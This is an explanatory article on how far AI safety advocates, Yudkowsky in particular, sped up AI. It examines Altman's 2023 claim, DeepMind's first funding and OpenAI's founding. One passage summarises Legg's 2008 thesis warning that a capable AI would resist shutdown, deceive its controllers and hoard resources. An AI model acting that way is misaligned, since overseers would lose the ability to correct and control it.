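# How much did AI safety advocates speed up AI? Public admissions and estimates

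## What does it mean to say that safety advocates sped up AI?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Some work in charities and universities, and many work inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Several have said that their own movement helped to create those companies and so brought the danger nearer. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said something similar about one advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Guesses at the size of the speed-up range from about a week for a single product to decades for the whole movement. They differ partly because people disagree about the history, and partly because people use the same words to answer different questions.

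### The people and the companies

Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher born in 1979, started out as an AI enthusiast. *The Plan to Singularity* described how to reach the Singularity, roughly the point at which machines smarter than people take over the work of making smarter machines, and proposed an institution for getting there. He posted the plan to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the institution followed on 27 July that year as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to an older version of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it was created to accelerate AI development and turned to the risks in 2005. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its leaders expect human extinction if AI development simply continues.

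Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI where much of the argument over this topic has taken place. Effective altruism is a related movement with many of the same members. Its followers try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and many concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best ways to do that.

The three companies that matter most are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in an email discussion that included Yudkowsky, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, but it got little attention. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit in December 2015.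 Its founding statement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), promised to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Longterm Wiki. They did so because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

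Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training technique often mentioned alongside these names. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI helped develop RLHF as a first step towards AI that does what people want, and the company later used it in ChatGPT.

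### AGI, timelines and the world that did not happen

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with a score from 0 to 100% on tests borrowed from human psychology. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes his definition for leaving out physical tasks such as moving around.

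The choice of definition matters more now than it did a few years ago. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack something essential. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that it had arrived. Neither named a test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that no test is generally accepted. So for Brockman, "how much earlier did AGI come?" is a question about the past, while for many others it is still about the future. Either way, the comparison only works if the definition stays fixed, because someone who uses a loose definition for the actual world and a strict one for the imagined world can arrive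 at any number of years.

In this literature, a timeline is the expected time until AGI arrives. "Shortening timelines" can mean either that a forecaster now expects AGI sooner or that something has brought its arrival closer. The claim that safety advocates sped up AI is about the second.

Saying that someone sped something up means comparing what happened with what would have happened if that person had not acted. Suppose a man collapses in a busy street and a woman phones for an ambulance at noon. If she had walked on, someone else would have phoned at two minutes past. Although she alone made the call, it would have come only two minutes later without her, and that delay is her counterfactual speed-up. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards, and it is high in a busy street. On an empty road at night, the same call might have a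 counterfactual speed-up of hours.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, applies this reasoning to choosing a job. Its *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* argues that in a crowded field, someone else is more likely to have done your work anyway, which reduces your impact. *A note about differential technological development*, an essay on whether safety research justifies its side effects, says that if you have a mainstream idea, someone else is likely to have it a few months or years later. Fewer people are likely to come up with an odd idea. Odd ideas are less likely to hasten AGI at all, but if they do, they are more likely to hasten it by a lot.

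### Four things that can come earlier or grow larger

The woman's call reached the ambulance service two minutes sooner, but the ambulance may not have reached the man any sooner. If every ambulance in town was out until ten past twelve, it arrived when it would have arrived anyway.

Arguments about AI run into this constantly, because at least four quantities can stand behind the word "speed-up":

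- the date when people began serious work aimed at AGI
- the date when a given product came out, such as ChatGPT in November 2022
- the amount of money that investors and companies put into AI
- the date when AGI arrives

The founding of DeepMind in 2010 may have given the world a head start of some years, if nobody else would have set up a company with that goal until later. Releasing a product earlier is a narrower kind of speedup, since the methods behind it may have existed for months, and holding back the release would not have stopped the research. To convert extra billions in funding into months of speedup, one has to know when the same money would have come anyway and how much progress it bought.

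These meanings are easily confused. Hobbhahn and Räuker, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, loosely define AI acceleration as whatever increases the pace of AI development, "i.e. shortens TAI timelines" (TAI is transformative AI, a concept close to AGI). Their definition equates a faster pace with an earlier arrival, but a faster pace this year brings TAI sooner only if the gain lasts.

Starting work on AGI earlier may not bring its arrival forward by the same amount, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose serious work begins in year 0 and takes twenty years, so AGI arrives in year 20. If work instead began in year 5 and still took twenty years, AGI would arrive in year 25, so the five-year head start would bring it forward by the full five years. But the late starters would have cheaper chips and could borrow five years of results from neighbouring fields. If this let them finish in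 seventeen years, AGI would arrive in year 22, and the head start would bring it forward by only two years. The pass-through is the fraction of the head start that remains when AGI arrives, here two fifths. If AGI also needed chips that nobody could afford before year 25, it would arrive in year 25 in either case, and the pass-through would be zero.

The cheap chips and borrowed results in this example are an overhang, meaning unused hardware or methods that build up during a delay and allow faster progress once it ends.

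*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a piece of speculative fiction that also makes an argument, tells a story of this kind. Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, still happens, but large chip purchases come years later than in reality, as does the first model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Language models first appear as a dull product inside cloud-computing services. Then the companies notice that larger models work better, and by the beginning of 2027 they are spending billions on 2027 chips rather than 2024 ones. By then the imagined world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, after what the story calls "a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending". The piece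 says that none of this is evidence, but it shows how someone could grant a large head start and still deny that AGI will come much sooner.

### Who is supposed to have done it?

"Safety advocates" can mean one person, such as Yudkowsky. The question is then what would have happened if he had gone into another line of work while everyone else carried on, including anyone who might have written similar things a little later.

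"Safety advocates" can mean the whole movement, including MIRI, LessWrong, the effective altruists, and their donors and conferences. The comparison is then with a world where the movement never existed. That world is much further from ours, and much harder to picture, than one without Yudkowsky alone, because it also lacks the people who might have taken his place.

"Safety advocates" can also mean the safety-motivated employees of AI companies. The natural way to judge their effect is to assume the company would have existed without them and consider who would have had their jobs instead. An engineer at OpenAI may have been easy to replace even if OpenAI was not.

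Individual counterfactual speed-ups can't simply be added together. In the ambulance example, suppose two people call at the same instant and nobody else is around for ten minutes. If only one of them had called, the ambulance would have come just as soon, so each has a counterfactual speed-up of zero, even though together they saved ten minutes. The sum can also be too large. If one person has the only phone and only the other knows the address, each can claim the full ten minutes, which adds up to twenty. So the movement could have sped up AI a lot even if each member's individual effect was small, and adding up several large individual effects may count the same years more than once.

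It is also unclear who belongs to the movement. Hobbhahn and Räuker divide the field into actors who are concerned with safety and actors who are not, but concede that there is no clear threshold between them. A similar difficulty came up in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a post about closing a shared workspace for safety researchers and effective altruists in Berkeley, California. Two people disagreed sharply over what share of "the field" was really trying to solve the problem, and a third suggested that they were counting different people. The share depends on whether the field includes everyone who ever received a grant with "AI safety" in its description, and whether it includes the staff at Anthropic who work on making models more capable. An estimate of how much the movement sped up AI will be larger if Anthropic counts as part of the movement, because the estimate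 then has to include the effect of Anthropic's models.

### Gross and net

Safety advocates have also done things that may have slowed AI down. Hobbhahn and Räuker mention that MIRI decided to keep its research results private by default because publishing them might help others build AGI sooner. Advocates have talked researchers out of working on more capable systems and have pressed for laws and release delays.

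The gross speed-up counts only what the movement did to bring AGI closer, while the net speed-up subtracts any slowing it also caused. If the movement brought AGI forward by three years by helping to found companies, and delayed it by one year through warnings and restraint, the gross speed-up is three years and the net speed-up is two. People who regret the founding of the companies usually have something like the gross figure in mind. A historian who imagines a world without the movement gets the net figure, because that world lacks the movement's warnings as well as the companies.

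Even the net figure measures only the change in date. It doesn't show whether the movement made the world safer or more dangerous, because the people who would otherwise have built AI might have acted differently as well as later. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a bystander pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages their spine, when the paramedics would have revived the person without that damage. The quiet-timeline story is the reverse, because the people who would have built AI without the movement come along later and take less care.

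### Why the size matters

The Lightcone post describes the effect on AI timelines as "quite large". One commenter recalled that in an earlier conversation the effect had sounded like maybe more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. The commenter wrote that a speed-up of over ten years "has some pretty heavy implications".

The size of the speedup matters. Someone who thinks the movement sped up AI by six months can accept that in exchange for safety teams inside the leading companies and for governments that have at least heard the arguments. But if the speedup was ten years, nearly as long as OpenAI has existed, they have to ask whether anything the movement achieved was worth as much as a decade of extra preparation, and whether its next well-meant project might do the same again.

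The harm from losing a year also depends on what the year was needed for. *A note about differential technological development* describes a toy model in which making AGI safe takes about 25 years of serial research, where each step must wait for the one before and adding people doesn't speed it up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the research does not finish, even if the same change adds 900 researcher-years of work that people can do in parallel. Hobbhahn and Räuker argue that every bit of acceleration is harmful when timelines are short. But if safety turns out to be easier than people feared, or gets easier with larger models, they think some acceleration may be an acceptable side effect of useful safety work or of keeping the most capable systems in careful hands.

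## What did Sam Altman credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with, and does the record bear it out?

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". As examples, he wrote that "certainly he got many of us interested in AGI", that Yudkowsky "helped deepmind get funded" when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that respectable people will discuss), and that he "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc." The full text appears in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023).

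Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this. He gave a reason in the same post, although the remark sounds like a joke. He thought the safest future had short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI arrives soon but improves gradually rather than far surpassing human ability within days. On that view, someone who brings AGI forward while progress is still gradual has made the world safer.

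Yudkowsky thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, so many readers took the post as a taunt. A Bloomberg newsletter, available as Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), raised the possibility that Altman was trolling him. Yudkowsky said he could not know, and Altman declined to comment.

The two men hardly knew each other. In December 2022 Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter, "So far as I can remember, we've never met." Later in February 2023 Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes. So if Yudkowsky influenced the founding of OpenAI in 2015, he did it through his writing or other people, not by talking to Altman.

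Later articles have mostly repeated the 2023 post. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile that also ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, includes Altman's remarks about both OpenAI and the prize. The New Statesman (2025) mentions the prize, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes the words about OpenAI. None of these articles cites a witness other than Altman for the claim about OpenAI.

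### Who are the "many of us"?

Altman did not name anyone. The clearest case among the founders of the big AI companies is Shane Legg of DeepMind, who credits a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Yudkowsky posted his plan for reaching the Singularity that same year, so he was still an enthusiast. Even if the talk did speed up AI, he gave it before he became a safety advocate.

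Legg also had other influences. Around that time he worked for Ben Goertzel, a researcher whose startup was trying to build a thinking machine. He has said that futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him in about 2001 that AGI was coming within decades. He then took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had defined a mathematically ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody could ever run it, but it gave Legg an exact definition of general intelligence to work with. Given these influences, it is hard to believe he would have ignored AGI if he had missed one talk.

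Yudkowsky's influence may be easier to see in Legg's fears. Legg's 2008 thesis ends by warning that a capable machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, deceive the people trying to control it and gather more resources than it needed, according to tianpan.co's (2026) summary of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis. Yudkowsky was making much the same argument. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum, that AI was his "number one risk for this century".

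The other two founders of DeepMind fit Altman's claim less well. Hassabis was a chess master at thirteen, then a games programmer, then a neuroscientist who studied how the brain uses memory to imagine new situations. His interest in AGI seems to have grown out of that work, and a LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on conflict resolution, and Hassabis reportedly pitched DeepMind to him over a game of poker. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, but that is much less than Altman claimed.

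Altman's interest in AI has other explanations. He spent time in Stanford's AI lab as a student before dropping out in 2005. In a February 2014 blog post, he named AI as the technology trend that a friend was probably ignoring. He thought AGI might work and would be the biggest development in technology ever if it did. His reasons for optimism included progress at private and recently acquired companies, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that the brain may learn with a single algorithm. The post doesn't mention Yudkowsky and reads like the work of someone following the technology news, though Altman may have read Yudkowsky years earlier and not listed him as an influence.

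There is better evidence that Yudkowsky drew employees into AI than that he drew founders. Between 2010 and 2015 he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction meant to teach readers how to think clearly. The journalist who profiled him for the New York Times reports routinely meeting employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that the book inspired their choice of career. Some of Yudkowsky's young followers went to work for MIRI, and others for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

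That is good evidence that Yudkowsky got many people interested, but weak evidence that he sped anything up. Nobody has counted these readers or found out what they would have done otherwise. By the mid-2010s, a talented young programmer had plenty of reasons to go into AI, including very high salaries. Some of the readers went into safety research, and others may have taken jobs that equally good engineers wanted.

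### How DeepMind met its first investor

The claim about DeepMind is easier to check, because it involves a particular investor and a particular sum of money.

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at University College London, in a research unit that combined neuroscience with machine learning. They wanted to start a company to build AGI, a goal most computer scientists then found slightly embarrassing. Metz and colleagues write that few people were interested in AI at all. Altman was therefore right that AGI was outside the Overton window at the time.

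Hassabis and Legg wanted Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who liked unfashionable ideas, to invest. The New Statesman notes that he had also given early money to Yudkowsky's institute. The institute ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky, Thiel and Kurzweil had started in 2006. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the August 2010 summit in San Francisco. According to Hagey, they went to meet Thiel, who often invited participants to his house.

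Millicosm's *Book Review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, gives the fullest account of what happened next, in which Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis noticed a chessboard in the living room, as he had hoped. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told them. He knew that Thiel loved chess and planned to use the game to get his attention.

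According to Tianpan.co, Hassabis had what he later called "literally one minute" with Thiel. He used it to explain that chess is such a good game because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel was intrigued and agreed to a proper meeting, and within months he had invested £1.4 million. Tianpan.co's account summarizes the same biography that Millicosm reviewed, but it doesn't mention Yudkowsky. The omission probably means little, because the summary also places the summit itself at Thiel's mansion, which seems to confuse the conference with the party.

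The accounts also give different dollar values for the £1.4 million investment. Metz and colleagues convert it to about $2.25 million and tianpan.co to $1.85 million, a difference due only to the exchange rate. The higher figure matches the rate in late 2010, when a pound was worth nearly $1.60. The lower figure would require a rate that the pound did not fall to until years later.

Hagey and Mallaby disagree more importantly about who made the investment happen. The relationship between Thiel and Yudkowsky is central to Hagey's account, and Wired's headline for an extract from her book credited it with launching the AI revolution. Mallaby gives more credit to Hassabis's preparation and to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. In an interview summarized by Shortform (2026), Mallaby said that Nosek championed the investment when most people thought AI was a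 dead end, and that Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners autonomy. Nosek later joined DeepMind's board.

Both accounts can be true, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Nosek could have argued for the deal afterwards. But the more the decision depended on Nosek, the less it matters that Thiel trusted Yudkowsky.

### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

The answer depends on what one imagines taking away.

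If Yudkowsky had been ill that evening, Hassabis would very likely have walked up to the chessboard by himself. He had prepared for a year, he was speaking at the conference, and Thiel regularly invited people like him home. He might also have asked Legg, or someone else who knew Thiel, to introduce him. If either is right, Yudkowsky's introduction saved DeepMind a few minutes, or perhaps a few weeks.

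That may understate the introduction's importance a little, because an introduction can also be a recommendation. Thiel had been funding Yudkowsky's work on AI for years and must have thought he knew something about the subject, so his endorsement could have made Thiel more willing to hear the pitch. But none of these accounts records what Yudkowsky said when he made the introduction, and in all of them Hassabis made a strong impression on his own.

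If Yudkowsky had gone into another line of work in 2000, his institute would not have existed, and perhaps the summit would not have either, though Kurzweil was famous and might have started something similar. But Thiel's interest in AGI had grown alongside his support for the institute, and without it he might have thought AI was a dead end, as other investors did. The institute therefore did more for DeepMind than the introduction did, because it provided a place where two unknown researchers from London could meet a billionaire who already took AGI seriously.

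Even then, DeepMind might have found its money elsewhere. Several other people backed it before Google bought it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became an adviser, but he had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's essays and might not have backed it without them. Elon Musk invested after meeting Hassabis in about 2012 at a conference organized by Thiel's fund, so that connection also depended on Thiel. Solina Chau, who invested for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, is a more likely alternative. She met Hassabis in 2012 and, according to tianpan.co, was interested in the science itself. She later put in $13.6 million, about six times as much as the first investment.

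The mood among investors changed quickly in those years. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto presented AlexNet, the image-recognition system. They then auctioned themselves to the technology companies and stopped the bidding at $44 million, when Google was ahead. By late 2012, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel did not want to put more money into DeepMind because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. (The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone could have thought AI too mainstream in 2012.)

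A company like DeepMind could hardly raise money from 2010, when DeepMind was founded, until about the end of 2012. If nobody had funded it in 2010, a lack of money might have held it back for about two years. This assumes that Hassabis and Legg would have kept trying, though they might have taken university posts instead, and that investors who wanted better image recognition would have funded AGI. AGI was still hard to raise money for in 2013, when Founders Fund pulled out of leading a $65 million round and DeepMind raised only about $25 million, even though it had built a system that learned to play Atari games by itself.

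The first £1.4 million was a small part of the more than $50 million that DeepMind raised before the sale, but it mattered because it came first and came from Thiel. Suleyman later admitted to bluffing that DeepMind had Thiel, Chau and Musk behind it, "all billionaires", when none of them had promised to fund it for as long as AGI might take. The bluff would have been harder without Thiel's investment.

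### Why did Altman and Musk start OpenAI?

Altman and Musk were the main founders of OpenAI, which they started with several researchers in December 2015. Yudkowsky's arguments, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the fear that Google would get to AGI first all influenced them, and these influences are easy to confuse.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in his July 2014 book that a machine much smarter than people could take control of the future, and that the first group to build one might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The next month Musk recommended the book on Twitter. In February 2015 Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

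Some of Bostrom's influence traces back to Yudkowsky. The two had argued about these questions for years, and the book discusses Yudkowsky's ideas at length. In the New York Times profile, Yudkowsky claims that a misunderstanding of one of his ideas led to the best-known example associated with Bostrom, a machine that destroys humanity to make more paper clips. But Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, and without Yudkowsky he would probably still have written a similar book about its dangers.

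When Altman published the second half of his post on AI risk in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI began, he thanked several people for reading drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism and was present at the founding of OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic. This is probably the best evidence from the time for Altman's claim. It shows that he knew the arguments and some of the people who made them, but not that they persuaded him to start a company.

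Two emails in which Altman proposed an AI lab to Musk in 2015 do not mention Yudkowsky. They became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. In the first, sent on 25 May, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran. A month later he sent a plan for a lab that would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". For the board he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy men, one of them Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to effective altruist causes.

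Altman's May email proposed the project to Musk more than a month before the quarrel that features in a well-known story about OpenAI's origins. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk and Larry Page, the head of Google, fell out over AI at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to a world in which humans merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and this led to OpenAI. Tianpan.co places a quarrel between Musk and Page at an earlier birthday party, in 2013. Musk's dispute with Google had been building for a while before the 2015 party. He had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind in January 2014, and Metz and colleagues report that he was still angry about losing it.

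Musk's later correspondence fits this explanation. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. In early 2018, when Musk wanted to merge OpenAI with his car company Tesla, he argued that even after a merger "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small", according to PC Gamer. These messages were written after OpenAI's founding, so they are weaker evidence about 2015 than Altman's email.

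Google was only one source of Musk's worry about AI. The Bloomberg newsletter credits Yudkowsky with helping to convince him of the risk. Metz and colleagues tell a more specific story, in which Hassabis alarmed Musk. Over lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, Musk explained that he wanted to colonize Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. Yudkowsky's writing may have made Musk more receptive to the idea beforehand or reinforced it later. But if Hassabis gave Musk the idea, Yudkowsky's part in convincing him was smaller than the newsletter implies.

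People who credit the safety movement with OpenAI often point to the movement's conferences. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. Musk attended and soon gave the institute $10 million for safety research. By some accounts he also got the idea for OpenAI there. Even if he did, OpenAI might have been founded without the conference, since Musk and Altman already knew each other and could have met at any time. To show that OpenAI depended on the conference, one would need evidence of something that happened there and would not have happened elsewhere, such as a decisive conversation or the recruitment of a researcher who could not have been found any other way.

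Still, fear of Google doesn't explain everything. Google also led in web search and online video, but nobody proposed a non-profit Manhattan Project to compete with it in those fields. Altman and Musk cared who built AGI because they thought it might come fairly soon and could be extremely dangerous. Hardly anyone had done more than Yudkowsky to spread that combination of beliefs.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine. If so, it makes little difference whether Google or someone nicer builds it. After OpenAI started, he cried by himself late at night, according to the Bloomberg newsletter. But OpenAI's plan partly resembled his own earlier thinking. In the 2000s he had hoped to build a "friendly AI" himself, and part of his institute's appeal was the idea that careful people should build AI before careless ones did. Altman could have absorbed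 that older idea without accepting Yudkowsky's later conclusion.

Yudkowsky may also have contributed to OpenAI indirectly, through DeepMind. He helped DeepMind meet Thiel, Thiel's fund brought Hassabis and Musk together, and Musk bragged to Page about his investment, which may have helped interest Google in buying DeepMind. Google's purchase then gave Musk and Altman a rival to fear. If Yudkowsky's help was essential to DeepMind, he was important to OpenAI too, even if Altman never read his work. But a total of his effects that included this route would count the same introduction twice, once under DeepMind and once under OpenAI.

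### More than anyone else?

Yudkowsky did get people interested in AGI. Legg is a clear case among the founders, and there are evidently many others among the employees of AI companies. It is much less clear that many of them would have stayed away from AI without him, and the evidence for Altman himself is weak.

The DeepMind claim is also true and is the best supported of the three. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, their first major investor. The introduction alone probably made little difference, since they had come to meet Thiel and were likely to meet him anyway. Yudkowsky's institute made a larger difference, because it had brought Thiel and the founders into the same small circle. Without the institute, DeepMind might have started a year or two later, or conceivably not at all.

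The claim about OpenAI is the weakest. Yudkowsky contributed to the beliefs behind the decision to start OpenAI, mostly through other people. But "critical" suggests that the founders would have decided differently without him, and the pressing reason in the 2015 emails is Google. Altman's word is some evidence, since he knows his own mind better than any historian does, but he wrote it more than seven years later, and the compliment conveniently undercut Yudkowsky's opposition to OpenAI.

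Yudkowsky invented none of the methods that modern AI runs on, which counts against Altman's claim that he did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Hinton's group set off the deep-learning boom, and in 2017 a team at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Thiel and Musk supplied money, and Hassabis and Altman built the companies. If Yudkowsky gets credit for everything DeepMind did after he introduced its founders to Thiel, then Thiel, who could have refused to invest, should get at least as much.

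The best argument for Altman's claim is that these other people were easier to replace than Yudkowsky. Several groups were training neural networks on graphics chips by 2011, so someone would probably have matched Hinton's result within a year or two. In 2000, by contrast, very few people were telling talented programmers that AGI was possible and that they should care about it. But Goertzel and Kurzweil were spreading the same message, and Kurzweil had a far larger audience than Yudkowsky.

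Yudkowsky is a reasonable candidate for the person who did most to get companies that aim at AGI founded earlier, though Legg and Hassabis also have strong claims. It is only a guess that he did most to bring forward AGI itself, because Altman's post gives no reason to think that founding DeepMind or OpenAI earlier brought AGI forward by the same amount.

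## What have safety advocates admitted about their own part?

Altman was praising an opponent, and the praise served his own interests. People inside the safety movement have made similar claims about themselves and their friends, but their admissions differ. Someone can admit they helped start a company but doubt that this changed the date of AGI by much, or think it changed the date a lot and be glad, as Altman was. People can also regret a decision they believe made no difference.

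### Starting the companies

The broadest admission comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. On 26 January 2023 he explained to the people who worked in Lightcone's shared offices in Berkeley why he was closing them, and Lightcone published his messages that March in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. He thought that effective altruists, rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and ideas about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI do what people want, had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It felt to him as though "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He wrote that he would feel better about a world where none of the three companies existed, though he was quite uncertain about that.

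Habryka concedes a causal role, calls the effect large, and leans towards thinking it did harm. He is speaking for the movement, since he founded none of the companies himself, and he doesn't describe how any of them came to exist. His statement shows what a well-connected insider believed, which is weaker evidence than testimony from someone who was present when the companies were founded.

Some of his reasons appear in notes from October 2022, which Lightcone published alongside the later messages. He wrote that people worried about AGI seemed to have produced "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI". He took this as a sign that they had made a real difference, and that people who think about AGI all day are much better at bringing it about than the average AI researcher. He also considered that the movement attracts intelligent people who are open to weird ideas, and that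 such people might do well in AI whether or not they worry about it, but he thought this explanation somewhat less likely.

If the duller explanation is right, much of that progress would have happened without the movement. Dario Amodei, for instance, had worked on AI at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, so he would probably have stayed in the field anyway. It is harder to say whether he would have found another employer as willing to spend money on ever larger language models.

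Habryka's other reason was that he thought a main effect of talking about alignment had been to get people excited about AGI and interested in racing towards it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who began reading Yudkowsky at fifteen, describes the same process in The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). As she tells it, Yudkowsky claimed that people could build an AI smarter than themselves, perhaps soon, which would change the world, and that getting it right would be extraordinarily difficult. She says many people accepted the first claim but not the second, and concluded that they should invest.

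### What Yudkowsky has said himself

Yudkowsky has been open about once wanting to hasten superintelligence. In 1996, as a teenager, he wrote that he had "had it with crack houses, dictatorships, and world hunger" and with 150,000 deaths a day. According to The TED AI Show, which quotes the essay, he then saw superintelligent AI as the way to end all this. The show says he changed his mind at around twenty. But he was already twenty when he posted his plan for reaching the Singularity in January 2000, so the change must have come a little later or taken some time.

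This admission shows what he wanted but not whether he succeeded, and he produced no AI system in those years.

He has been far harsher about OpenAI, though he mostly criticizes other people. In a 2021 Twitter thread, he wrote that OpenAI's launch had done such enormous harm that everything else its participants had done with their lives was "a rounding error". The remark set off a long discussion on LessWrong, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. According to Big Think, he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in 2025 that he realized "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this" on the day of the launch.

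In a podcast interview in February 2023, Yudkowsky came closest to conceding that the movement had played a causal role. He recalled a conference about the risk of AI disaster that Elon Musk had attended, presumably the one in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the problem. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said, and he called it nearly the worst possible way of doing anything. But he blamed Musk, who he thought had chosen openness and acceleration so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite.

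Besides Musk, the guests at the 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI included Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who all became well known for their work on AI safety. So people who took the risks seriously were talking about OpenAI before it existed, and some of them later joined it.

An online commenter went much further than any of these statements, writing that "by his own admission" Yudkowsky mainly got a ton of people interested in AI, helped OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, and made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. The commenter gave no link. Someone who replied vaguely remembered Yudkowsky saying things like that, but the only example they offered was a tweet along the lines of everyone getting along until Elon blew it all up. That sounds like the 2021 thread in which Yudkowsky complained about the loss of a "nascent spirit of cooperation". If so, he was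 blaming Musk in that tweet, not admitting a part of his own. No primary source for the admission has turned up. The supposed admission closely resembles what Altman wrote about Yudkowsky in 2023, so the commenter may have mistaken Altman's words for Yudkowsky's.

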